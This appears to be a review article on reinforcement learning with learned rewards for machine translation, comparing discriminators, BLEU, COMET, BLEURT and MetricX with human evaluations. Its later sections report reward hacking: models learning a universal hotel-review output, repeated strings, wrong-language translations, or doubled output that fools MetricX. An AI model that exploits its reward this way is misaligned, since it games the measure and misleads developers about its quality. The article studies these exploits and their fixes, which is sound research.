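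The studies directly contradict each other on one point, the effect of centring the reward on zero. When Choshen and colleagues did this, their translation model stopped learning altogether, which they took as a sign that the reward had not caused the gains. Kiegeland and Kreutzer found it to be one of the most useful changes. The two groups used different data and models, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer's Transformers were considerably smaller, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

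### A simpler way to match text GANs

Choshen and colleagues based part of their suspicion on work on text generation without a source sentence. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) compared adversarial models with maximum likelihood models sampled at a lower temperature. On the artificial task that SeqGAN introduced, where a lower score means more probable sequences, SeqGAN scored 8.74 and its best later rival in the comparison scored 6.91. A maximum likelihood model, trained without a discriminator, scored 9.40 at the normal temperature and 5.50 at a temperature of 0.4.

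At a temperature of almost zero, the score improved to 4.58, but the model produced the same sequence every time. Because the measure ignores variety, Caccia and colleagues varied the temperature and compared the models on both quality and variety. On news text, they compared the maximum likelihood model at a temperature of 0.8 with LeakGAN, one of the stronger adversarial systems. The maximum likelihood model's sentences matched real text better (a BLEU score of 0.32 against 0.27, using sequences of up to five words) and overlapped less with each other (0.41 against 0.51).

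Caccia and colleagues built a text GAN from the best published techniques and gave it 300 tuning trials, six times as many as the maximum-likelihood model, so the comparison favoured the GAN, if anything. The GAN still did worse at every level of variety. Its best versions had long maximum-likelihood pre-training and the smallest learning rate, so they stayed close to their pre-trained state. Entropy dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began, which fits the peakiness effect. Later work narrowed the gap. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) presents a GAN that did slightly better than maximum likelihood on one combined measure of quality and variety, though its text appeared less varied on another measure.

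Sampling temperature is a less direct explanation for the gains in translation. Adversarial-NMT and BR-CSGAN both produced their test translations by beam search, which looks for highly probable output instead of sampling at random, so random sampling was not holding back their maximum likelihood baselines.

### How much does reinforcement learning add to a strong model?

A year after the Adversarial-NMT paper, its first author, Lijun Wu, returned to the question with BLEU as the reward. Most earlier work had used shallow recurrent networks, so *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) tested REINFORCE on Transformers with large training sets. Wu and colleagues ran each setting at least five times and averaged the BLEU scores.

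| Training | English–German | English–Chinese | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 27.02 | 34.12 | 24.29 |
| BLEU reward | 27.23 | 34.47 | 24.72 |
| BLEU reward with a learned baseline | 27.25 | 34.43 | 24.73 |
| BLEU reward plus maximum likelihood | 27.48 | 34.63 | 25.04 |

The reward alone added 0.21 to 0.43 BLEU, about as much as in Choshen and colleagues' experiment. Mixing in maximum likelihood training with a weight of 0.3 raised the gain to between 0.46 and 0.75. Sampling mattered here too. When the rewarded translations came from beam search instead of random sampling, the reward alone added at most 0.18, probably because beam search returns near-copies of one translation, leaving little to compare.

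The learned baseline, a small network that predicts the reward, made no difference. This agrees with Kiegeland and Kreutzer, who also found that a learned baseline didn't help. Their improvement came from a running average of past rewards.

Extra text raised the score more than reinforcement learning did. Maximum likelihood training on an additional 4 million Chinese and 7 million English sentences, each paired with a machine translation, raised the Chinese–English score from 24.29 to 26.13. Reinforcement learning then added 0.60, so it still helped a stronger model. But BLEU was both the reward and the evaluation metric, and none of the reported comparisons used a constant reward.

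### How good was the original evidence?

The papers that introduced learned rewards relied mostly on differences in BLEU, as was normal in the field. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers published from 2010 to 2020. BLEU was the only measure of quality in 74.3% of them, and in 82.1% of those from 2019 and 2020. Significance testing had become much rarer since 2016, and nearly 40% of the papers from those two years compared their scores with figures copied from earlier work.

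Copied scores are risky because BLEU depends on how the text is processed before scoring. Marie and colleagues scored the same output from one Japanese–English system after several common kinds of processing and got results from 25.5 to 27.8. For a Chinese–English system, the results ranged from 36.6 to 39.5. Researchers also can't run a significance test against a copied score, because the test requires the other system's translations.

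The main weakness of Adversarial-NMT's gain over maximum likelihood is that both baseline scores came from other papers. Wu and colleagues computed BLEU with a script whose developers warned later that year that its scores are unlikely to be comparable between research groups. The comparison with MRT is safer because Wu and colleagues ran MRT themselves on German–English and reproduced its published score on English–French. This comparison also had significance tests and a human evaluation. However, the generator had a single recurrent layer, and they don't say how many times they trained it.

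Yang and colleagues tested BR-CSGAN on a Transformer as well as a recurrent network, so weak baselines are less of a concern there. But they report no human evaluation, significance test or number of runs, and all their gains over maximum likelihood were below 2 BLEU. In an example from Marie and colleagues, one Japanese–English system beat another by a statistically significant 1.1 BLEU, but human judges preferred the other system, which also scored higher on the character-based metric chrF. Readers may not notice a gain of that size or agree that it is an improvement.

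Repeated runs would have been especially valuable because adversarial training is so sensitive to its settings. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, calls the approach "still in its infancy and rather brittle". Caccia and colleagues found that most official text GAN programs tended to produce only a few different outputs, which made the published results hard to reproduce.

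### What happened when other groups tried it?

The closest thing to independent replication comes from researchers who used adversarial training as a baseline for their own methods. Kong and colleagues trained a recurrent Chinese–English model with a convolutional discriminator like the one in Adversarial-NMT, and BLEU rose from 36.76 to 37.54, a statistically significant gain. MRT reached 37.92, reversing the original ranking. However, it processed only 300 words per second in training, compared with 1,000 with the discriminator.

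Yang and colleagues had found the opposite on their own Chinese–English data, with 35.05 BLEU for the discriminator alone and 34.64 for MRT. So a discriminator seems to raise BLEU, but research groups have reported different results on whether it beats training on BLEU.

On the German–English talk subtitles, Adversarial-NMT scored 3.11 BLEU more than its copied baseline in the original paper. Zhang and colleagues' own version gained only 0.40, from a starting model that already scored higher than the original did after adversarial training. This smaller gain suggests that much of the original difference came from the baseline, although a stronger starting model also leaves less to gain, and researchers have little reason to tune a rival method as carefully as their own. On Chinese–English, Zhang and colleagues' version gained 1.30.

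Ahn and colleagues had less success on the related task of rewriting machine-translated English to improve it. Their recurrent GAN's output scored far below the original machine-translated text.

Kong and colleagues' human raters gave translations higher adequacy ratings when the model was trained with an ordinary discriminator than with maximum likelihood alone. These ratings are better evidence than any of these BLEU scores. But the sample was small, and the study didn't include a constant-reward run to show how much of the improvement would have come from further training alone.

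## What happens when the reward is learned from human ratings instead?

People have rated the quality of hundreds of thousands of machine translations in the annual WMT evaluations. A neural network can learn to predict such ratings, and its predictions can serve as the reward. Developers usually freeze this network before using it to train a translation model, so the reward for a given translation doesn't change during training.

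Two kinds of rating are common. In direct assessment, a rater scores each translation from 0 to 100. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional translator marks each error and its severity, and a formula adds up the penalties, typically 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. A rater would probably find nothing wrong with "The minister is staying in office this week" and at least one major error in "The minister will now resign this week". The ratings would therefore rank the first translation above the second, which BLEU does not do.

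### From text to rating

COMET, which dates from 2020, is a popular metric of this kind. Züfle, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *COMET-poly*, describe its basic form. A pretrained language model turns the source $x$ and the translation $y$ into lists of numbers, $e_x$ and $e_y$, and a small network (MLP) computes the score from them:

$$f(x,y) = \text{MLP}\big(e_x,\; e_y,\; |e_x - e_y|,\; e_x \odot e_y\big)$$

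The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists number by number. The last two inputs compare the translation with the source, so the score can reflect whether their meanings match. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared difference between $f(x,y)$ and the human rating.

Scoring a translation from the source alone is called quality estimation (QE), and COMETKiwi is a QE metric from the COMET family. COMET can also use a reference translation, which makes the task much easier. Züfle and colleagues trained COMET with and without references on 600,000 rated translations and tested both versions on WMT's 2024 ratings in eleven language pairs. The correlation between scores and ratings was 0.105 without a reference and 0.245 with one. Giving the QE version a second machine translation of the same sentence for comparison raised its correlation to 0.160.

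BLEURT compares the translation only with the reference, not the source. According to *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021), BLEURT starts from the language model BERT and trains in two stages. It first learns to predict several automatic scores, including BLEU, on artificial examples, and then learns from WMT human ratings from 2017 to 2019.

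Google's MetricX predicts an MQM-style score from 0 (best) to 25 (worst). It can take the source, the reference and the translation as input. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) explains that developers can turn it into a quality estimation metric by leaving the reference blank.

### How ratings differ from human-or-machine labels

A discriminator's labels require no extra annotation, but they are the same for every machine translation, good or bad. Because ratings differ between machine translations, a network trained on them learns to rank those translations, as REINFORCE requires. In a 2007 comparison, Albrecht and Hwa had already found that ratings worked better for evaluation.

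A perfect predictor of human ratings would score "will not resign" and "is staying in office" about the same. Even a perfect discriminator would give a lower score to whichever phrase the translation model overused. But the predictor would not preserve variety, since the translation model could maximise its reward by always producing the top-rated translation.

Unlike a discriminator's score, a predicted rating doesn't depend on the translation model, so a metric trained once can reward many models. It can also filter training data, choose among candidate translations and evaluate finished systems.

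Human ratings are expensive, and they cover some languages far better than others. They also become outdated, as Kulesza and Shieber warned. A frozen metric has the same problem during training, because the translation model may start to produce translations unlike any the raters saw. Züfle and colleagues note that metrics tend to perform worse on such unfamiliar translations.

### A first step: similarity of meaning

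An early alternative to BLEU learned from paraphrases instead of ratings. Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond BLEU*, trained a sentence encoder $g$ on 16.77 million pairs of English paraphrases, so that sentences with the same meaning get similar lists of numbers. Their reward, SimiLe, compares the translation $y$ with the reference $y^*$:

$$\text{SimiLe} = \Big(e^{\,1-\frac{\max(|y^*|,|y|)}{\min(|y^*|,|y|)}}\Big)^{0.25}\cos\big(g(y^*),g(y)\big)$$

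The cosine measures similarity of meaning, and the first factor penalises any difference in length. Without this penalty, the translation model could learn to write long sentences full of repeated words.

Wieting and colleagues compared SimiLe with smoothed BLEU as the reward in minimum risk training (MRT). They used eight candidates per sentence and mixed MRT with maximum likelihood training. Training on SimiLe gave the higher BLEU score in all four language pairs. On German–English, for example, BLEU was 27.52 before MRT, 27.92 after training on BLEU and 28.56 after training on SimiLe. Yang and colleagues had seen the same pattern with their discriminator.

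One reason is that BLEU gave both candidates the same score in about 15% of pairs, compared with 1% for SimiLe, and MRT can't learn anything from comparing tied candidates. BLEU also ranked some pairs wrongly. For the reference "All that stuff sure does take a toll", BLEU gave 25.98 to "None of this takes a toll", written by the model trained on BLEU, and only 18.85 to "All of this is certain to take its toll", written by the model trained on SimiLe.

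Translators then rated 200 sentences per language from 0 to 5 for how well they conveyed the reference's meaning.

| Source language | Maximum likelihood | BLEU reward | SimiLe reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| Czech | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| German | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Turkish | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

SimiLe was statistically significantly better than maximum likelihood only on Russian, and it was significantly worse on Turkish, mainly because of repetition. A rating of 1 means the topic is right but the meaning is different, so all these models were poor. Each was trained on fewer than 300,000 sentence pairs. Using BLEU as the reward raised the BLEU score in every language pair but raised the human ratings only on Turkish.

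### BLEURT as the reward

Shu and colleagues used BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, as the reward, along with stronger translation models. For each source sentence, the model produced ten candidates by beam search. Training then pushed the model to score the candidate with the highest reward above the one with the lowest, by a margin proportional to the difference in reward. Comparing only two candidates saved memory, which mattered because BLEURT is itself a large network.

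BLEURT scores rose on all four language pairs, but BLEU fell on three. BLEU fell most on Japanese–English, from 28.81 to 20.75, while BLEURT rose from 0.154 to 0.202. People who compared the Japanese–English translations judged the BLEURT-trained model more adequate than the original in 26% of cases and less adequate in 29%, with ties in the rest, so any decline in adequacy was much smaller than an eight-point BLEU loss would normally indicate.

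The table combines the human evaluation results for three language pairs. It gives the share of sentences on which at least two of the three raters preferred the first model, then the share on which at least two preferred the second. Coverage is how much of the content the translation keeps.

| Comparison | Adequacy | Coverage | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT reward against maximum likelihood | 24% to 22% | 23% to 17% | 21% to 21% |
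| BLEU reward against maximum likelihood | 26% to 16% | 22% to 16% | 21% to 17% |
| BLEURT reward against BLEU reward | 27% to 23% | 25% to 22% | 23% to 23% |

Shu and colleagues conclude that training on BLEURT tends to improve adequacy and coverage, but their evidence is weak. Each row of results covers at most 150 sentences, so a lead of 24% to 22% is a difference of about three sentences, and training on BLEU gave a bigger lead over the original model on adequacy. Few of the raters could read the source, so they judged translations mainly against the reference, as BLEURT does.

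Shu and colleagues also inspected 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply while BLEU fell. They judged 25 of them better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse, so a higher BLEURT score usually meant a better translation in these cases, despite the lower BLEU score.

### Rewards for single words

A score for a whole sentence doesn't show which word was wrong, and BR-CSGAN's rollouts were a slow way to find out. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) used xCOMET, a version of COMET that also marks errors as minor, major or critical. Each token gets a reward of 8 if it is in a correct stretch of text, 4 if it is in a minor error, 2 if it is in a major error and 1 if it is in a critical error. If xCOMET marks only "now" as an error in "The minister will now resign this week", the other words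 keep their full reward.

Training used PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the model. The results below are for Tower, a language model specialised in translation, on English–German. COMET-22 was not part of the reward, but it belongs to the same family as xCOMET.

| Training | BLEU | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on references | 45.14 | 72.18 |
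| BLEU, one reward per sentence | 46.07 | 72.26 |
| xCOMET, one reward per sentence | 45.59 | 72.73 |
| BLEU, one reward per token | 46.13 | 72.22 |
| xCOMET severities, one reward per token | 46.92 | 74.66 |

Using xCOMET to reward whole sentences raised the COMET-22 score by 0.55, while using BLEU to reward individual tokens added almost nothing. Combining xCOMET with token-level rewards raised the score by 2.48. With NLLB, a translation model for 200 languages, whole-sentence xCOMET and BLEU rewards again produced similar results.

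The size of the penalties mattered too. On English–French, the standard MQM weights (0, −1, −5 and −25) gave a COMET-22 score of 85.97, no better than the 86.01 from supervised fine-tuning. The gentler 8–4–2–1 scale gave 87.17. Oddly, the character-based score chrF fell by 7.5 points on this language pair while BLEU rose.

Two professional translators rated 200 English–German translations from 0 to 100. Their average scores for the NLLB model were 64.5 and 54.2 after supervised fine-tuning, 66.8 and 57.6 with whole-sentence xCOMET rewards, and 66.9 and 56.1 with token rewards. The human references got 76.0 and 60.0. Rewarding xCOMET seems to have helped by two or three points, with no sign here that token rewards were better than whole-sentence ones. In a second evaluation, with Tower and longer texts, token rewards led by 2.3 points. Ramos and colleagues didn't include a BLEU-trained model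 in either human evaluation, so the evidence that xCOMET is a better reward than BLEU comes only from automatic metrics.

The better scores come at a price. xCOMET took 0.08 seconds per token, roughly 390 times as long as BLEU.

### Training without references

Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiments suggested that a reward is most useful where there are no references, and a QE metric can provide a reward without them. Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, trained NLLB to translate from English into 13 languages, using only about 1,000 English sentences. Half of the reward came from COMETKiwi and half from the similarity between source and translation as measured by LaBSE, a model that gives sentences with the same meaning similar lists of numbers, even in different languages. They included LaBSE to guard against fluent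 translations that don't match the source.

The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has become common for large language models. For each source sentence the model samples $K$ translations, and each one's reward $r_i$ becomes an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

Like MRT, GRPO compares translations of the same sentence with each other, using their mean reward as a baseline. It then divides by the standard deviation of their rewards, which makes small differences in reward count as much as large ones.

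Translation into all 13 languages improved on chrF++, which was not part of the reward. With the smaller of two NLLB models, the gains ranged from 0.10 for Arabic to 5.07 for Traditional Chinese. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on human translations of the same sentences. After three passes through the data, this worked better than the reward for most languages, but often only slightly. For Basque, the reward worked better, with a gain of 2.93 against 2.48.

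They conclude that the gains are largest where the model starts out weakest. Traditional Chinese fits that description, but among the other languages the correlation between starting score and gain was positive, at 0.67, so languages with higher starting scores tended to gain more. chrF++ scores are hard to compare across scripts, but a weak start could also limit gains, because a weak model samples few good translations to reward and COMETKiwi is less reliable for languages with little training data.

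Human readers compared 50 pairs of translations in each of four languages without knowing which model had produced them. For Traditional Chinese, where the gain was largest, they preferred the new model in 68% of cases and the old one in 8%. For Turkish, Bengali and Polish, their preferences did not differ significantly from chance. NLLB tends to confuse Traditional with Simplified Chinese, so the readers may have preferred the new model partly because it used the right script.

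### Which rewards do current models use?

Recent translation models built on large language models usually combine several rewards. In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared BLEU, COMETKiwi and the sum of the two as rewards. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language model with GRPO on 13,130 examples. These are the English–Chinese results.

| Reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
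|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
| BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| BLEU + COMETKiwi | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |

Training on either reward alone raised that reward's own metric but did little for the other, or lowered it. COMETKiwi alone lowered BLEU by eight points from the original model. Training on the sum of the two rewards kept most of the COMETKiwi gain and gave the highest BLEU score, much as BR-CSGAN's mixture had in 2018. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data reached 74.29 on XCOMET, two points below the model trained on the combined reward. But XCOMET is closely related to COMETKiwi, and without human ratings it is hard to tell which of these four models translates best.

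The main rewards in Tencent's *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) are XCOMET and a score from DeepSeek-V3, a general language model instructed to rate the translation. The report lists neither BLEU nor chrF as a reward. The developers worried that XCOMET might miss specialised terms, so they added a reward for the share of key terms that match the reference. They also penalised repetition, which tended to appear late in training and could make training collapse.

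Google's TranslateGemma, from January 2026, has five rewards:

- MetricX, used without a reference.
- AutoMQM, a language model fine-tuned on MQM ratings, which marks errors and so provides rewards for individual tokens.
- chrF, the only one of the five that uses a reference.
- A language model with instructions to mark phrases that don't sound like a native speaker.
- A general reward model that also covers tasks such as reasoning and following instructions.

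The fourth reward measures something close to what the discriminator measured, whether a person could have written the text, but it relies on a prompt instead of training on human and machine examples. The chrF reward also measures something different in this stage, because its references were translations by Gemini, another Google model. The developers had used MetricX to select these translations from 128 candidates per sentence. So chrF rewards similarity to another machine's output, and MetricX influences training twice.

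Professional translators used MQM to compare the largest TranslateGemma model with Gemma 3, the general model it started from, in ten language pairs. TranslateGemma had clearly fewer or milder errors in seven of them. On English–Marathi, the penalty fell from 4.7 to 3.1. The two models were about level on both pairs with German as the target, and TranslateGemma was worse on Japanese–English (13.4 against 11.6) because it mistranslated names. This is some of the best human evidence for a current system trained on learned rewards. But TranslateGemma also went through supervised fine-tuning, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that stage from the effect of the learned rewards.

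### Are metrics and reward models the same thing?

MetricX began as a tool for evaluating translations, and TranslateGemma's general reward model comes from research on training chatbots. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that metrics and reward models are the same kind of object, since each takes a text and produces a score that should agree with human judgement. Developers use metrics to evaluate a model and reward models to train it. Discriminators are also this kind of object, since they score how human a text looks.

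Gehrmann complains that two research communities study these models separately, under different names, and repeat each other's mistakes. In a sample of papers from 2021 to 2025, less than 10% of citations were from one field to the other. Almost 40% of the citations in papers on reward models were to other work on rewards and reinforcement learning.

To show the downside of this, Gehrmann tested COMETKiwi on a benchmark for reward models. The benchmark's paper reported that large language models struggled to pick the better of two similar translations and suggested that the task needed more sophisticated methods, but it didn't test a translation metric. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on the hard examples, where guessing would get 50%.

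| Model | German–English | English–German | Chinese–English | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| COMETKiwi (2022) | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

COMETKiwi has 550 million parameters, far fewer than Aya Expanse's 32 billion. It had the best score on English–Chinese and came within a point of the best on English–German. For translations into English, it was behind both larger models and not far above chance. These results support Gehrmann's point that the benchmark should have included a metric, but they don't show that metrics make better rewards in general.

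Gehrmann also accepts that metrics and reward models have different purposes. A metric should measure a clearly defined quality in a way that other researchers can reproduce. A chatbot's reward model has to cover many tasks and reflect its developer's policies, such as which requests to refuse. Translation is a narrow enough task for one model to serve both purposes, but evaluating a system with the same model used to train it is circular. For this reason, TranslateGemma's improvement on MetricX, from 4.04 to 3.09, is weaker evidence than the translators' MQM scores.

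## How do translation models exploit a learned reward?

A translation model can learn to earn higher rewards without translating any better. This is reward exploitation, also called reward hacking or overoptimisation. It happens because every reward is an imperfect measure of quality, and training makes high-scoring output more likely even when the score is undeserved. Gehrmann connects it with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

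Some exploitation occurs even when nothing looks wrong. Write the reward of a translation as $r(y) = q(y) + e(y)$, where $q$ is its true quality and $e$ is the scoring error. Picking the highest-scoring of many translations tends to pick one with high quality and also one with a generous error. If $q$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed, the share of the extra reward that reflects extra quality is, on average,

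$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2} = \rho^2$$

where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of quality and error, and $\rho$ is the correlation between reward and quality. With a correlation of 0.5, only a quarter of the gain in reward is real.

That formula assumes that the translations resemble those used to measure the correlation. Training can lead a model to produce quite different translations, on which the reward may be much less accurate. Even an unfamiliar subject can make a metric less accurate. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues, 2026), metrics scored between 0.78 and 0.83 for agreement with people on chemical texts, a domain absent from their training data, while people scored 0.96 for agreement with each other.

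### Can a model exploit BLEU?

BLEU had this problem before anyone trained a neural translation model on it. In 2012, Preslav Nakov, Francisco Guzmán and Stephan Vogel found that tuning a statistical system on BLEU+1, the smoothed sentence-level version, produced translations that were too short. The smoothing helps short output most. An eight-token translation contains five 4-grams, so if none match, adding 1 to both the matches and the total gives a precision of 1/6. A four-token translation contains only one 4-gram, so the same smoothing gives 1/2. The brevity penalty is supposed to cancel the advantage of short output, but BLEU+1 leaves the penalty unchanged.

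Gehrmann recalls that rewards based on word overlap also led models to write disfluent text full of matching words, and says that metrics that compare meaning greatly reduced the problem. An experiment in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, by Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), suggests that neural metrics can do worse than BLEU. They trained Transformers by maximum likelihood in six translation directions, then continued with minimum risk training (MRT), using a different metric as the reward in each run. Two neural metrics caused a collapse, but BLEU never did.

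The BLEU runs were uneventful partly because there was little left to gain. Yan and colleagues had already used BLEU to choose the starting models, and on English–German no later version scored higher. BLEU is also immune to the worst failure they found, a single sentence that scored well as a translation of anything, because no fixed sentence can share 4-grams with every reference.

### What could a discriminator reward by mistake?

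A discriminator learns whatever separates human translations from the model's, and accuracy is only one of the differences. The 2001 Microsoft classifier did well without access to the source, so it can't have relied on whether the meaning was correct. Albrecht and Hwa's tests showed that extra cues can make a classifier's scores a less accurate measure of quality.

Length is an obvious cue for the discriminator. Suppose that 30% of human translations in a corpus have more than 25 tokens but only 15% of the generator's do, and that the discriminator has learned only this difference. The formula for a perfect discriminator, applied to length alone, gives a reward of $\log(1+0.30/0.15) \approx 1.10$ to a long translation and $\log(1+0.70/0.85) \approx 0.60$ to a short one. The generator can then nearly double the reward for a short translation by padding it past 25 tokens.

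Unknown words are another possible cue for the discriminator. Early NMT systems wrote a placeholder for any word outside their vocabulary. If the generator uses the placeholder more often than the human translations do, the discriminator can treat it as a sign of machine translation. The generator could then raise its reward by writing a common surname where the source has a rare one. The translation would read better but be worse for the user, because a later program can fill in a placeholder but won't detect a wrong name.

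Human translations also have recurring patterns. In a corpus of parliamentary debates, many passages open with the same forms of address, so a generator might earn a higher reward for adding "Mr President" where the source has no such address.

A discriminator's scores are also least reliable for text unlike its training examples. Adversarial-NMT had a mild version of this problem, since its discriminator trained on beam search output but had to score random samples.

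For translation, all of these cues are inferences. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues reported which features their discriminators relied on, or compared the reward with human ratings as training went on. The closest to direct evidence is in the 2017 version of BR-CSGAN. The generator often fooled its discriminator by the end of adversarial training, but after a few more passes through the data, the discriminator could recognise most of the generator's translations again.

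When Ahn and colleagues gave the discriminator more weight, their small GAN produced seemingly random words, which could be a sign of exploitation or just of unstable training. Readers preferred Adversarial-NMT's translations to those of MRT, so any exploitation there did not cancel out the improvement. The evidence of exploitation is much stronger for frozen reward models, including the one Li and colleagues tested in a pilot for RIVAL.

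### One translation for every source

When Yan and colleagues used BLEURT as the reward for English–German translation, the BLEURT score rose by 15% and BLEU fell to zero. The model had learned to translate almost any English sentence as a garbled German hotel review, which praises the location and the staff and contains the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit" (roughly "help-helpful"). It produced one version of the review for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences and an almost identical version for another 386.

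BLEURT scores a translation by comparing it with a reference, but it can give high scores to unrelated text. It gave one hotel review 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call such sentences universal translations.

Training on BARTScore, which rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, led to another kind of exploit. On German–English, the trained model often produced only "Mallorca!" repeated many times. Repeated text is easy to predict, so it can get a high score based on probability. In a variant of the experiment, the model learned a universal suffix, a string that it could add to a correct translation without lowering the score.

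The hotel review probably came from the training corpus, which contains thousands of near-identical hotel reviews, so a translation model trained on it can easily produce one. Yan and colleagues suspect that BLEURT's own training data has a similar bias, but they didn't retrain the metric to test this. The reviews can't be the whole explanation, because training on BLEURT also collapsed for English–Chinese, which used a different corpus. It didn't collapse in the three directions into English.

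Training on COMET went better. On English–German, it raised COMET by 13% and a related metric by about 10%, while BLEU fell by 15%. The model may have chosen different words with the same meaning, or the two neural metrics may share a weakness, since both start from the same pretrained language model. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't expose a defect shared by all the metrics.

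One of two remedies tried on the English–German model was to mix maximum likelihood training back in. With a weight of 0.4 or 0.6 on the BLEURT reward, the other metrics stayed level or improved. Adversarial-NMT and BR-CSGAN both spent about half of their updates on maximum likelihood training, which may have protected them from this kind of collapse.

The other remedy was to reward BLEURT and a second metric together, so that a translation had to score well on both. To check for repeated sentences, Yan and colleagues calculated the entropy of the output across the test set, which is 11.55 bits when all 3,003 translations are different. With BLEURT alone, the entropy was 6.58 bits, about what a model would get by using 96 sentences equally often. Adding either COMET or BERTScore, which matches words by meaning, raised it to 11.55.

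### How a rare error takes over

Translation models can also exploit quality estimation (QE) metrics, which, unlike BLEURT, don't need reference translations. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested three QE metrics as rewards and found exploitation with each.

One example is a short Chinese heading about how to drink Red Label whisky. A correct English translation scored 2.84 on the QE metric. A version in German scored 4.58, and a version that went on to list five pieces of advice, such as never drinking alone, scored 5.60.

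He et al. trained their models with a simple method called RAFT. The model generates eight translations of each source sentence, the metric scores them, and the model trains on the highest-scoring one as if it were a reference. The cycle then repeats with new sentences.

Training on the highest-scoring translation from each set of eight can spread a rare error quickly. Suppose that 1% of the model's translations are in the wrong language and that the metric always scores these highest. The chance that a set contains at least one is $1-0.99^8$, or about 8%, so 8% of the new training examples are in the wrong language. If the model learns to match those examples exactly, the share rises to $1-0.92^8$, or about 49%, in the next round and over 99% in the one after that. Real training moves more slowly, and the error doesn't always score highest, but He and colleagues likewise found that errors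 of length and language were rare through the early and middle stages of training and then surged.

To fix this, they rejected any translation that was in the wrong language or had an implausible length compared with the source. The table shows results for NLLB trained on one of the QE metrics. The reward included neither COMET nor BLEURT.

| Direction | Metric | Before | QE reward | QE reward with checks |
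|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Ukrainian | COMET | 83.1 | 85.2 | 84.5 |
| | BLEURT | 70.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| Ukrainian–English | COMET | 71.1 | 64.7 | 77.7 |
| | BLEURT | 62.7 | 33.2 | 67.0 |
| Ukrainian–Czech | COMET | 73.2 | 70.5 | 83.1 |
| | BLEURT | 61.5 | 29.7 | 70.3 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | COMET | 57.3 | 73.8 | 72.0 |
| | BLEURT | 43.4 | 30.1 | 55.1 |

The reward alone helped on English–Ukrainian, where the model was already strong, but badly damaged translation in the other three directions. On Czech–Ukrainian, COMET rose by 16.5 points while the translations became much worse. He and colleagues read the output and found much of it was in the wrong language. COMET and the QE metric are closely related, so neither detected this error.

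BLEURT scores exposed the failure here, even though BLEURT had given hotel reviews high scores in Yan and colleagues' experiment. A metric that makes a poor reward can still be useful for checking a model trained on a different objective.

The checks don't always matter. When He and colleagues trained the language model Llama 2 on the same reward for the same translation directions, its average BLEURT score rose from 58.6 to 69.6 without the checks and to 69.5 with them. The checks also can't detect a fluent, made-up translation of normal length, and programs that identify languages are unreliable for very rare languages.

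Professional translators compared the Llama model trained with checks to the version before reward training. They judged the new translation better or equally good in 92.5% of cases for English–Chinese and 87.3% for Chinese–English. These figures include ties, so they show that the reward seldom made a translation worse, but not how often it made one better.

### The holes in MetricX

*Mending the Holes*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University, found similar failures in MetricX, one of the strongest metrics available. The paper reports MetricX scores on a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is best. It shows the scores MetricX gave several bad Chinese translations of an English sentence about safety in gymnastics.

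| Output | MetricX |
|---|---|
| An English paraphrase, with nothing translated | −3.08 |
| A Chinese translation written out twice | −2.91 |
| A translation into Korean | −2.36 |
| A Chinese translation with added content | −2.05 |

These scores are for a single sentence, but they are very lenient. On the scale that human raters use, −3 corresponds to three minor errors. MetricX was even more lenient in other examples from the paper. When the task was to translate a French sentence into German, it gave near-perfect scores to a French paraphrase (−0.37) and an Italian translation (−0.35).

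A translation model can exploit MetricX by writing its translation twice. Developers trained MetricX to score translations both with and without a reference, and it receives all its input as one string of text. The second copy sits where a reference would normally be, so the translation appears to match its reference perfectly. A language model with half a billion parameters learned to do this in 100% of its outputs, but larger models did not.

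Translation models can also exploit a learned reward by translating into the wrong language. When LLaMAX, a language model with 8 billion parameters that covers about 100 languages, was trained with MetricX as its only reward, the share of its translations in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%.

### Patching the reward

WALAR addresses this problem by adding two checks to MetricX. One is a program that identifies the language of the translation. If the language is wrong, the reward is −25, regardless of the MetricX score.

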